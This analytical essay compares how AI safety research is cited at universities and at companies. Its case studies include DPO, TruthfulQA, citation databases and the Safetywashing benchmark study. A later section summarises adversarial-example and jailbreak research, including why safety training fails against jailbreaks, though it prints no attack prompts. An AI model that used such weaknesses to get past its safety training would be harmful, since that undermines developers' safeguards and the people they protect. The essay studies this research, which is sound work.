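The citation gap between companies and universities also exists outside safety research, so it is not a penalty for working on safety. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and the citation impact of these papers grew. They also increasingly cited other industry-funded papers, which leaves fewer citations for everyone else. Some of them may have university authors, so this is not quite the same divide as in the table.

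Some of the companies' lead comes from the models they release. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that teams with industry members produced more of the highly cited, state-of-the-art models, while purely academic teams did better on novelty. Citation totals don't measure who had an idea first, as the history of learning from human preferences illustrates.

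*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* allows a partial comparison of universities' safety papers with their other papers, because the team also searched for papers on eight areas of risk that matter once people are using a system. The averages below are the paper's citation totals divided by its paper counts.

| Area | Share that is safety research | University papers | Mean citations, universities | Company papers | Mean citations, companies |
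|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 53 | 17 | 9 | 138 |
| Misinformation | 38% | 53 | 26 | 8 | 69 |
| Finance | 18% | 36 | 48 | 9 | 194 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 55% | 28 | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 38% | 16 | 12 | 6 | 97 |
| Advertising and hiring | 28% | 16 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Audits and disclosure | 85% | 15 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Copyright | 94% | 3 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

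Together, the university papers in these areas average about 23 citations, almost the same as the 22 for all the universities' generative AI papers. But this includes finance papers, which raise the average and are rarely about safety. Without them, it is about 18. Excluding finance also lowers the companies' average to about 58, compared with 78 for all their papers. Papers on these risks are therefore cited somewhat less than other papers at both kinds of institution, so the cause does not seem specific to universities.

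The shortfall could simply reflect the papers' age, if researchers took up these topics recently. Many rows also contain so few papers that one famous paper could greatly change the average. The table covers a narrow part of AI safety and leaves out most alignment research, the field RLHF belongs to.

### A university method that spread

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

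Their starting point was the usual goal in RLHF, which is to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The size of the penalty depends on a number called β. For any reward function, a known formula gives the best possible model under this goal. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

reward of an answer = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a constant

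The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It cancels out because the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model.

Suppose β is 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so each of two answers has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If training doubles the probability of the answer people chose and halves that of the one they rejected, the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen answer rises to 80%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to make the choices in a dataset as likely as possible under this formula.

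The group tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than the full-size InstructGPT. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF, and it matched or exceeded RLHF in the quality of summaries and of answers in short dialogues. It also needed much less computing and could reuse preference data that others had already published. These features help explain how a university group could compete with OpenAI, which had its own contractors and much larger models.

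Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, called the DPO paper a breakthrough in making this research accessible. When it came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools. Researchers took until about the autumn to find the right data and settings, and a wave of work followed. DPO ranks second among the papers from NeurIPS 2023 in Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026), which uses citations in papers and patents.

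All six authors were at Stanford, and one also worked at the CZ Biohub, a research institute. The first three contributed equally and listed the more junior authors first, so the most visible credit went to early-career researchers. DPO shows that academics as well as companies can write famous papers about alignment methods.

Whether the paper is a counterexample depends on the definition of safety research. According to its introduction, choosing a model's desired behaviour is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". A method for making models behave as people prefer fits the broad definition, and classifiers that go by titles and abstracts might well count it as alignment training. In the sample of generative AI papers, the word "control" in its abstract would have got it past the first filter for safety research, but a language model would still have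 had to classify it as safety research.

The case for counting DPO as safety research in the narrow sense is weaker. The paper doesn't present catastrophic risk as its motive, and its experiments test sentiment, summaries and dialogue. DPO can also train a model on any set of preferences, good or bad. But InstructGPT's tests were equally ordinary, and it came from OpenAI's alignment team. Someone who counts InstructGPT as a success for safety research but not DPO would be judging the authors' employer or intentions more than the work.

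### How far the success extends to other academics

RLHF and DPO are strong evidence against the view that a connection to safety keeps researchers from citing a paper. Christiano and colleagues openly discussed misalignment in 2017, and their method still spread throughout the industry. The success of DPO suggests that academics can gain a lot from this kind of work, at least at a university as strong as Stanford.

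These papers are weak evidence of what an academic should expect, because they were chosen after they became famous. Thousands of researchers could have tried to improve RLHF in 2023, and a ranking of the most influential papers leaves out those whose work was hardly cited. The average of 22 citations for university papers on generative AI is a better starting point for a new doctoral student, though the typical paper probably has fewer.

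These papers also don't show how evaluators treat safety research as such. A committee could admire DPO's inventors as machine-learning researchers without caring about safety. Someone whose safety work doesn't also improve products can't expect the same reception.

If anything, the RLHF papers support the idea that citations steer researchers toward some safety topics over others. Companies' safety citations are concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, while universities have far more citations than companies for work on ethics and bias. An academic who wants citations has reason to work on a method that chatbot developers will use rather than a problem that matters only for systems that don't exist yet.

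## TruthfulQA and how a count changes with the database

Academics who can't afford to train large models can still write the tests that developers use to compare them. Creating a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, takes far less computing than developing a new training method. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford wrote TruthfulQA, one of the best-known benchmarks from safety research, with Jacob Hilton of OpenAI.

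### What TruthfulQA tests

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including their mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued that a model can therefore give a false answer because it has learned its training text well. They called such answers imitative falsehoods. A larger model should make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it might repeat superstitions more often because it imitates people more closely.

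TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and finance. The team tested the first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380, which they did not test first. Because they chose questions they expected GPT-3 to get wrong, its score is not an estimate of how often it was wrong in ordinary use.

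TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it made no false claim, so a model could score 100% by replying "No comment" every time. The team therefore also judged whether answers were informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, and both truthful and informative on 21%. The human scores were 94% and 87%, but they came from only one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

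Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When the team changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. This supports the idea that the false answers came from imitating people's misconceptions and not only from the questions' odd phrasing.

Those scores describe models from 2021, and researchers have since found faults in the test, especially in its multiple-choice version. The original method compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer separately. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges that many people instead showed the model all the options at once, which let it pick the odd one out. The post introduced a version with only two options per question. Its scores closely tracked the old ones, which suggests that models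 had not relied much on picking the odd one out.

The wording of TruthfulQA's answers is another weakness. *Judging by the cover*, an audit from the University of Utah, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A model could gain points from such cues without knowing anything about the subject.

### Why people keep citing it

Researchers who report a TruthfulQA score normally cite the paper. A team presenting a new model or training method may report scores on a dozen benchmarks and cite the paper for each, whether or not it is interested in truthfulness. Critics of a benchmark cite it too.

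Known flaws don't necessarily slow a benchmark's use. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a LessWrong post about the weaknesses of the multiple-choice version, one of the benchmark's authors said he was keen for people to make better versions. Another commenter called improving old tests "somewhat 'unsexy'" but thought someone should fund it because so many benchmark collections automatically include TruthfulQA. As long as they do, researchers who run those collections will keep reporting its scores.

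The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest's ranking puts TruthfulQA first among the papers from ACL 2022, the leading conference on language processing. An evaluator who knew nothing about AI safety would recognise the conference and the citations as signs of success. Evans later left Oxford. He now runs an independent non-profit in Berkeley, according to *Owain Evans*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. People leave universities for many reasons, so his move is not evidence of a penalty.

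Most benchmarks get far fewer citations than TruthfulQA. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that safety papers that introduced a benchmark averaged fewer citations than those that did not. One likely reason is that developers have to keep using the same tests to compare new models with older ones. Early benchmarks then collect most of the citations, and a later one may get few even if it is better. An academic who writes a safety benchmark today is unlikely to get as many citations as TruthfulQA did.

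### One paper, several counts

TruthfulQA's citation count varies widely between sources. By late 2024 the paper had more than 1,300 citations, probably in Google Scholar. Awesome LLM Papers, an online reading list, showed 269 in October 2025 without naming a database, and Scinapse, a search engine for academic papers, showed 138 in December 2025. Papers don't normally lose citations, so Scinapse's later count, about a tenth of the 2024 figure, must come from a different way of counting.

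Citation counts for whole careers also vary, sometimes on a single page. Rankless' *Owain Evans* (2026), a profile built from OpenAlex data, lists both 3,600 citations for 48 papers and 554 "indexed" citations for 11 papers.

| What someone counted | Citations | Where the figure appears | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | more than 1,300 | probably Google Scholar | late 2024 |
| TruthfulQA | 269 | Awesome LLM Papers, database not given | October 2025 |
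| TruthfulQA, conference version | 138 | Scinapse | December 2025 |
| Evans, 48 papers | 3,600 | Rankless, from OpenAlex | April 2026 |
| Evans, 11 "indexed" papers | 554 | Rankless, from OpenAlex | April 2026 |

Rankless counts a citation as indexed only if it comes from an indexed paper that others have cited. Few papers published last month will qualify, and many of the papers that cite AI safety research are new, so the rule probably removes a large share of the field's citations. TruthfulQA alone had more than twice as many citations in late 2024 as Evans's whole career had in Rankless's indexed count in April 2026.

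The profile also probably includes a paper by somebody else called Evans. It lists the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* among the places where Evans has published, but that journal stopped using that name in the early 1980s. Rankless warns readers that its records may be incomplete and may confuse one author with another.

All of these are second-hand copies, but someone who looked up Evans in a hurry could find either 554 or 3,600, and would form a very different impression of him depending on the number.

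### What the databases leave out

Some of the variation comes from coverage, meaning how many of the citing papers a database contains. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2021), in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations’ COCI*, measured coverage in 252 subjects. In 2019 they collected citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006, using six databases. They merged the lists into a total of about 3.1 million citations and calculated the share each database contained.

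| Subject area | Google Scholar | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 88% | 61% | 48% |
| Social sciences | 88% | 40% | 33% |
| Humanities, literature and arts | 87% | 31% | 25% |

Citation counts vary by database because each database chooses its contents differently. Google Scholar automatically adds almost any document on the web that looks academic, while Scopus and Web of Science cover only selected publications. Forum posts and papers from unlisted workshops add nothing to anyone's count there. Google Scholar's larger counts are not always better, since they include duplicates and documents that no reviewer has seen.

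On these figures, a typical computer scientist would lose about 31% of their citations if an evaluator used Scopus instead of Google Scholar. A social scientist would lose about 55% and a humanities scholar about 64%. Researchers who study AI policy or the philosophy of alignment could therefore lose more than those who run experiments, if most of their citations come from colleagues in those subjects.

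The difference in coverage that Martín-Martín and colleagues measured is too small to explain a tenfold gap, though. In computer science, they found only about 1.4 times as many citations in Google Scholar as in Scopus. But their study used papers from 2006, long before the surge in language model preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication). They also described an earlier study of 65,000 articles still awaiting publication, in which Microsoft Academic had two to five times as many citations as Scopus, mostly because it covered preprint repositories and merged each preprint with the published version.

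A paper's citations can also be spread over several records. TruthfulQA first appeared as a preprint in September 2021. It was published in the ACL proceedings in May 2022 with its own identifier, and TIB, a German research library, gave the dataset another in December 2024. Researchers cite different versions, so each record gets only part of the total unless a database merges them. Scinapse lists 138 citations under the ACL identifier, so it probably leaves out most of the citations to the preprint. InstructGPT's missing record in the data on generative AI papers is a more extreme case of the same problem.

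Missing citations put safety researchers at a disadvantage only if they lose a larger share of their citations than their competitors do. Preprints are common throughout machine learning, so a committee that relies on Scopus will see low counts for nearly all its candidates in the field. If it sees 60% of everyone's citations, the order of the candidates stays the same. A safety researcher could lose a larger share by publishing mostly on forums, or by having readers who do, but this is unlikely for someone whose papers appear at ACL or NeurIPS.

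### A score that divides the credit

Some rankings combine several citation measures and adjust them for co-authorship. *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas, 2020) updates one such ranking, which covers all fields and uses citations from Scopus. It is often called the list of the world's top 2% of scientists, and it includes the 100,000 highest scorers overall and the top 2% of each subfield. Universities publicise it, and University College Dublin (2024) announced that 168 of its authors were on the list. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Updated science wide author databases* (2024), the ranking uses Scopus data unaltered, so a researcher who finds an error must ask Scopus to correct it and wait for the next annual edition.

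Rinner (2024), in *top scientists*, explains that six indicators make up the ranking's score: total citations, the h-index, an adjusted h-index called the hm-index, citations to papers the person wrote alone, citations to papers written alone or as first author, and citations to papers written alone or as first or last author.

The hm-index works like the h-index, except that each paper counts as one divided by its number of authors. Suppose someone has ten papers, each with four authors and 50 citations. Their h-index is 10, but each paper counts as only a quarter toward the hm-index, so their hm-index is 2.5. If they had written all ten papers alone, both indices would be 10.

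The score is the sum of six terms, one for each indicator. Each term is log(1 + the scientist's value) divided by log(1 + the highest value any scientist has for that indicator), so the maximum score is 6.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, shows how this works for a researcher who publishes in teams. TopSciNet's *Hendrycks, Dan*, a third-party copy of his entry in the 2025 data, gives these figures with self-citations excluded:

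| Indicator | Hendrycks |
|---|---|
| Total citations | 8,329 |
| h-index | 22 |
| hm-index | 5 |
| Citations to papers written alone | 0 |
| Citations to papers written alone or as first author | 8,089 |
| Citations to papers written alone, as first or as last author | 8,163 |
| Composite score | 3 |

TopSciNet rounds the hm-index and the composite score to whole numbers. The exact values are in the spreadsheet that the publisher Elsevier releases with the ranking. Even with rounding, the 22 papers behind Hendrycks's h-index together count as no more than about five and a half papers, so his average share of each is at most a quarter.

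Although Hendrycks was first author of the papers that brought 97% of his citations, he has no solo papers, so the score gives him zero for that indicator. This lowers his score considerably because the score uses logarithms. If the highest value for every indicator were 100,000 (an invented figure), a single solo paper with 100 citations would raise his score by about 0.4 through that indicator alone. Another 8,329 citations to papers on which he was neither first nor last author would add only about 0.06 through total citations.

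Hendrycks ranks 314,686th in the world by this score, despite having more than 8,000 citations. He qualifies for the list through his subfield, artificial intelligence and image processing, where he ranks 7,155th of 458,615 researchers, in the top 1.6%. His overall rank partly reflects his relatively short career, because the ranking also includes scientists who have collected citations for forty years. Elsevier's spreadsheet contains both total citations and the composite score, so someone could separate the effects by ranking AI researchers on each and seeing whose rank changes.

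Adjusting citation counts for co-authorship affects anyone who works in large teams, in safety or elsewhere. Within safety, it favours people who write alone, as many theorists do, if Scopus covers the places where they publish. It disadvantages junior members of large experimental teams.

### Whether a much-cited safety benchmark measures safety

People who want more safety research may care less about careers than about whether universities reward the right work. A highly cited safety benchmark may not measure anything specific to safety, even though it looks like a good sign on both counts. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested dozens of models to see whether safety benchmarks do. The title refers to presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. Hendrycks is the last of the paper's twelve authors, most of whom had posts at the Center for AI Safety.

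The study had three steps:

1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of the 12 scores that captured the most variation between the models, a method called principal component analysis. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
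3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated rankings about 0%, and opposite rankings −100%.

The results varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
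| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI systems) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
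| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. If one combination of the 12 ability tests explains 70.8% of the variation in their scores, a typical test among the 12 must have a correlation of about 84% with it. TruthfulQA's 81.2% is almost as high, so on this evidence it behaved much like another test of general ability. The team concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general ability closely. These include ETHICS, which team members Hendrycks and Basart helped create, so the criticism applies to their own work as well as to rivals'.

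The team found that the correlation between TruthfulQA and capability scores was still 69.7% among base models, which have not yet been through the training that turns them into chatbots. This counts against another possible explanation for the high correlation, that companies that spend more on making a model capable might also spend more on making it truthful. The two scores would then rise together even if the benchmark measured something separate.

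This reverses the pattern of 2021, when larger models did worse on TruthfulQA and no model clearly beat random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Newer models may have learned from better-filtered text, or from web pages that discuss the benchmark's questions. Either way, TruthfulQA was built on the premise that bigger models would not solve the problem by themselves, and by 2024 that premise largely no longer held for the multiple-choice version.

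Ren and colleagues argued that if models become more truthful anyway as they improve, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that stay the same or get worse, such as flattery or knowledge of weapons. They also pointed out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Truthfulness can still be important when the correlation is high.

A developer who reports a TruthfulQA score cites the paper whether the score reflects a new safety method or just a bigger model, so citation counts don't separate the two cases. Developers may even prefer benchmarks that track general ability, because a new model will usually beat the old one on them. If so, citations would favour the safety benchmarks that add least to what other tests already measure. This is a guess, because Ren and colleagues did not look at citations, but comparing their correlations with citation counts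 for papers of the same age would test it.

Ren and colleagues also thought that some researchers present work on general ability as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. They gave no figures for how often this happens. If it is common, a safety label must help with at least some funders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label only damages a career.

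## University work on adversarial robustness and jailbreaks

Universities have led much of the research on how AI models fail under attack, and this work is the strongest evidence against a citation penalty for academics. It took off in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a model works on inputs designed to make it fail. Once chatbots became popular, some of the same people turned to *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

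### Four papers and their citations

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) studied how to measure a network's resistance to adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and David Wagner was his adviser. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. By June 2025 it had 11,403 citations in Google Scholar, according to *Influential Security Papers*, a ranking that Konrad Rieck ran until September 2025. This was the most of any paper in the ranking, which covers leading security conferences since 1980. The ranking put it 7,157% above the average for its year, which implies an average of about 157 citations for 2017 papers at these conferences.

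Carlini had moved to Google Research by 2019, when he gave the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and was at Google DeepMind in 2023. Like Evans's departure from Oxford, his move is not evidence that universities undervalued him.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied how to train networks that withstand a precisely defined class of attackers. All the authors were at MIT. The paper was a poster at the ICLR conference in 2018, the ordinary format for an accepted paper, but the March 2026 edition of Paper Digest ranks it second among the 2018 ICLR papers. Paper Digest publishes ranks and not citation totals, so its list doesn't show how far the paper is ahead of a typical one.

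The MIT group listed its authors alphabetically, which matters for measures that give extra weight to first and last authors. The composite score behind the "top 2%" list would give Madry and Vladu, but not the three authors listed between them, extra credit for this paper because of their surnames.

Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023. They studied whether chatbots' safety training holds up against software-generated inputs, and whether different companies' models share the same weaknesses. Andy Zou was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where his co-authors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter were associate professors, according to the university's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The others worked at the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind. Because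 the paper came out as a preprint, conference rankings don't include it, and there is no set of papers from the same venue to compare it with. An evaluator would have to look up its citation count directly, preferably in a database that covers preprints well.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, all then at Berkeley, studied why safety training fails to prevent jailbreaks. AMiner, an academic search engine, lists 974 citations for the paper but gives no date for the count. That is about twenty times the average of 47.8 reported in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* for language model safety papers that did not introduce a benchmark, though the two figures may come from different databases and dates. A fairer comparison would use AMiner's average for papers from NeurIPS 2023, where *Jailbroken* appeared.

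NeurIPS reviewers also rated *Jailbroken* highly. The conference accepted 3,540 of its 13,300 submissions that year (27%), as Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. The organisers gave *Jailbroken* an oral presentation, which conferences reserve for a small minority of accepted papers. A hiring committee that ignored citations would still have seen this sign of the paper's quality.

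### Why later papers cite this work

These papers are highly cited partly because they gave the field a common way of testing. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini wrote that papers before his most cited one often did not define how small a change to an input had to be, or compare a new method with older ones. He and Wagner did both, and spelled out technical choices that most researchers now treat as standard. By 2018, researchers proposing a defence routinely tested it against the methods of Carlini and Wagner and of Madry and colleagues. Researchers who report such a test normally cite the paper it came from, just as those who report a TruthfulQA score cite TruthfulQA.

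Carlini thought the MIT group's method had become the usual choice because it was simpler. He also thought its name had helped, and regretted not naming his own method.

The field also works as a running dispute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences whose contributors include Carlini and Madry, says that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". Each round of the dispute produces citations:

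1. A team proposes a defence and cites the attacks it has tested it against.
2. Another team breaks the defence and cites the paper that proposed it.
3. The next team to propose a defence has to show that it avoids the earlier mistake, and cites both papers.

A defence that fails can collect many citations, and the earliest papers collect the most. Suppose ten equally good papers appear one after another, and each cites all the earlier ones. The first ends up with nine citations, the fifth with five and the tenth with none.

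Paper Digest's rankings for 2018 fit this account. The top ICLR papers include the one by Madry and colleagues and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a defence paper ranked eighth. At ICML, a paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on circumventing published defences ranks third, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, on fooling classifiers with physical objects, ranks thirteenth. Attacks and defences both did well, but the credit went partly to the same people, since Athalye was the first author of both ICML papers.

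Robustness papers also have potential readers in two fields, machine learning and security. Security researchers were publishing attacks so that others could fix the weaknesses long before chatbots existed. According to ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, most of the top-cited recent cybersecurity papers concern machine-learning security or blockchains. In ETO's data, American articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019–2024 average 43.3 citations, compared with 23.2 for American cybersecurity articles in general. The difference between adversarial machine learning and the rest of cybersecurity may be larger, because the cybersecurity average probably includes some of the same articles.

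Jailbreak papers also have a citation advantage. The two most cited 2024 papers in TU Berlin's *Security Papers from the 2020s*, part of Rieck's ranking, are about jailbreaks. The most cited, Xinyue Shen and colleagues' study of jailbreak prompts already in circulation, had 699 Google Scholar citations in July 2025, compared with an average of about eight for 2024 papers in the ranking.

Working between two fields can also hurt researchers. Carlini recalled that he and Wagner first submitted their paper to the European version of the security symposium, which rejected it. One reviewer said it was "not a computer security paper" and should go to a machine-learning conference, and others said it had "no real insights". The American symposium published it within a year. The delay was short, but a doctoral student applying for jobs that winter could not have listed the paper as a publication.

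Carlini does not think the citations measure the paper's importance. By 2022 it had more citations than the papers that introduced two of the main techniques for breaking ciphers, which he considered about a hundred times more important. He called citations "a terrible metric of impact" and attributed his success mostly to luck, because he had chosen the subject at exactly the right time. He said that knowing he would always have this paper let him take more risks, but that he had also stopped writing papers he knew were not "important", because people now expected more of him.

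### How widely the gains are spread at Carnegie Mellon

A department's famous papers are weak evidence of its other researchers' prospects. Carnegie Mellon is a good test case because it produced 646 AI safety articles in 2019–2024, more than any other organisation in ETO's data. Those articles averaged 90.3 citations, nearly twice the average for American safety articles.

ETO's second table for the same period lists 126 Carnegie Mellon articles averaging 365.7 citations. These are almost certainly the ones in the worldwide top 10%, which ETO calls "top-cited". Multiplying articles by average citations gives about 58,300 citations for all 646 articles and about 46,100 for the 126. About a fifth of the articles received 79% of the citations, and the other 520 averaged about 24 each.

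The same calculation works for other organisations that appear in both tables.

| Organisation | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Mean citations | Articles in the worldwide top 10% | Their share of the organisation's citations | Mean citations of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 79% | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 74% | 28 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 74% | 23 |
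| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 72% | 25 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 71% | 22 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 81% | 26 |

Carnegie Mellon's lead over the other universities comes entirely from its top articles. Its remaining articles do no better than Stanford's or MIT's and slightly worse than Berkeley's. Microsoft's remaining articles, at 26, are also in the universities' range. On this evidence, companies and universities differ mostly in how many very successful papers they produce and how successful those papers are.

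An average of 24 is still respectable. American safety articles outside the top 10% average 17.9 citations, compared with 10.5 for the equivalent American AI articles. But a Carnegie Mellon student's work should be compared with other AI articles from Carnegie Mellon, which probably also do better than the national average. The typical article among the 520 probably has fewer than 24 citations, because some have far more and raise the average.

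For an early-career researcher, 24 citations per paper may be enough on some measures. Five papers with 24 citations each give an h-index of 5, the highest that five papers allow. Total citations depend much more on having a very highly cited paper. If each of the five papers independently had Carnegie Mellon's 19.5% chance of reaching the top 10%, there would be a 66% chance that at least one did. But the chances are not independent, because some research groups produce several successful papers and others produce none. A student's adviser may therefore matter more than the number of papers.

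The Carnegie Mellon figures are an imperfect guide to robustness research. ETO defines safety broadly, so the 646 articles include work on fairness and explainability. ETO also uses full counting, so if its database includes the paper by Zou and colleagues, that paper counts in full for both Carnegie Mellon and Google.

Carnegie Mellon has lost its lead in the number of top-cited safety articles. It had more than any other organisation in ETO's data for 2018–2023, but in the 2019–2024 data it has 126 to Tsinghua's 145. Its articles average more than twice as many citations as Tsinghua's.

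### Whether these researchers would have done as well on another topic

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still argue that they are not evidence about safety research, because the robustness researchers were able people in a fashionable part of computer science who would have been well cited whatever they studied. Many also did not describe their work as AI safety, so evaluators had no safety label to hold against them.

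The objection is a strong one for the two earlier papers. Carlini and Wagner filed theirs under cryptography and computer vision, and Madry and colleagues described their aim as a "security guarantee". In his 2019 talk, Carlini gave two reasons for caring about adversarial examples, to make machine learning robust and to make it better. Neither depends on concern about advanced AI. Sources differ on whether this work counts as safety. ETO includes robustness, though it notes that there are no widely accepted standards for what belongs to the field, while *Whose Safety?* treats attacks on image classifiers as reliability research. A hiring committee in 2018 would have seen someone doing this work as a security or machine-learning researcher.

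The claim that these people would have had the same citations anyway is weaker. Carlini had spent the first half of his doctorate becoming good at writing attack papers, so he would probably have done well in another part of security. But his paper has more than 11,000 citations, about seventy times the average of roughly 157 for 2017 papers at the leading security conferences, and ability can't easily explain a gap that large. He thought someone else would have written the paper just as well if he hadn't. If he is right, most of the citations came from the topic and its timing, and a researcher of ordinary ability who chose the same topic in 2016 would also have gained from it.

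In their work on jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues wrote about models that developers had trained "for safety and harmlessness", including early releases of ChatGPT, and proposed two reasons why this training fails. First, a model's goals can conflict, for example when training to follow instructions pulls against training to refuse harmful ones. Second, safety training may not cover every kind of input the model can handle, so the model may be capable in an area where it has never learned to refuse. Both reasons explain how an attempt to make AI behave as intended goes wrong, so this is safety research, whatever its label, under any definition that covers current systems.

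Zou and his co-authors were open about the paper's connection to AI safety. Zou wrote on his website that he was interested in AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, was listed on the paper alongside Carnegie Mellon. The university publicised the work, and the *New York Times* covered it the day it came out. At least in 2023, a doctoral student could do work openly labelled as safety and have his university advertise it.

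Someone who uses the narrow definition could still object that jailbreaks mainly concern people misusing today's chatbots, not AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. This fairly describes most of the work. Whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar situations matters for both problems, but a paper on jailbreaks can succeed with readers who care only about misuse. Companies need their products to withstand misuse, and security researchers can study a jailbreak like any other software weakness. A researcher worried about deceptive AI systems cannot count on either audience.

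### Whether the field is getting crowded

The success of the early papers has attracted many competitors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page on the company Gray Swan's website, Zou and colleagues wrote that their 2023 paper had set off "a gold rush of research" into jailbreaks and defences. They have an interest in saying so, but red-teaming was among the largest safety topics in both conference counts, which supports their claim.

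Crowding need not reduce anyone's citations straight away, because each new paper also cites earlier work. In an invented example, researchers publish 1,000 jailbreak papers in a year, and each cites 20 earlier papers, including the same five famous ones. The famous five gain 1,000 citations each, and the other 15,000 citations are spread over the rest of the literature. If that is 3,000 papers, they gain an average of five each. If output then stays at 1,000 papers a year while the rest of the literature grows to 6,000, that average falls to 2.5, but the famous five still gain 1,000 each. Ordinary papers therefore gain fewer citations once the field stops growing quickly, and famous papers are affected last.

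The available counts up to the middle of 2025 are mostly for famous papers, and these were still rising. Successive editions of Rieck's ranking, all using Google Scholar, allow a direct comparison:

| Paper | Earliest count | Middle count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10,260 (December 2024) | 11,001 (April 2025) | 11,403 (June 2025) |
| Shen and colleagues | 372 (January 2025) | 563 (May 2025) | 699 (July 2025) |

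In the counts from *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* and then TU Berlin's *Top-100 Security Papers*, Carlini and Wagner's paper gained about 185 citations a month between December and April and about 200 a month after that. Shen and colleagues' paper gained about 48 and then 68 a month. These are only two papers, both chosen because they were at the top of a list. Rieck closed the service in September 2025 because Google had begun to block automated access to Google Scholar, so the series can't be extended in the same way.

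ETO's figures for adversarial machine learning cover the whole subject, about 33,000 articles from 2019–2024. Over that period, annual output fell by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany, but grew by 105% in China and 395% in India. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, and the other is in Singapore. American safety output grew by 66% over the same years, so Americans did not lose interest in safety as a whole. Some may have left robustness because it had become crowded, or because the problem had proved hard to solve. Others may have moved from image classifiers to language models, where their new papers might fall under a different heading.

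The citation advantage of adversarial machine learning also varies by country:

| Country | Adversarial machine learning, mean citations | All AI, mean citations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.3 | 33.9 | 28% more |
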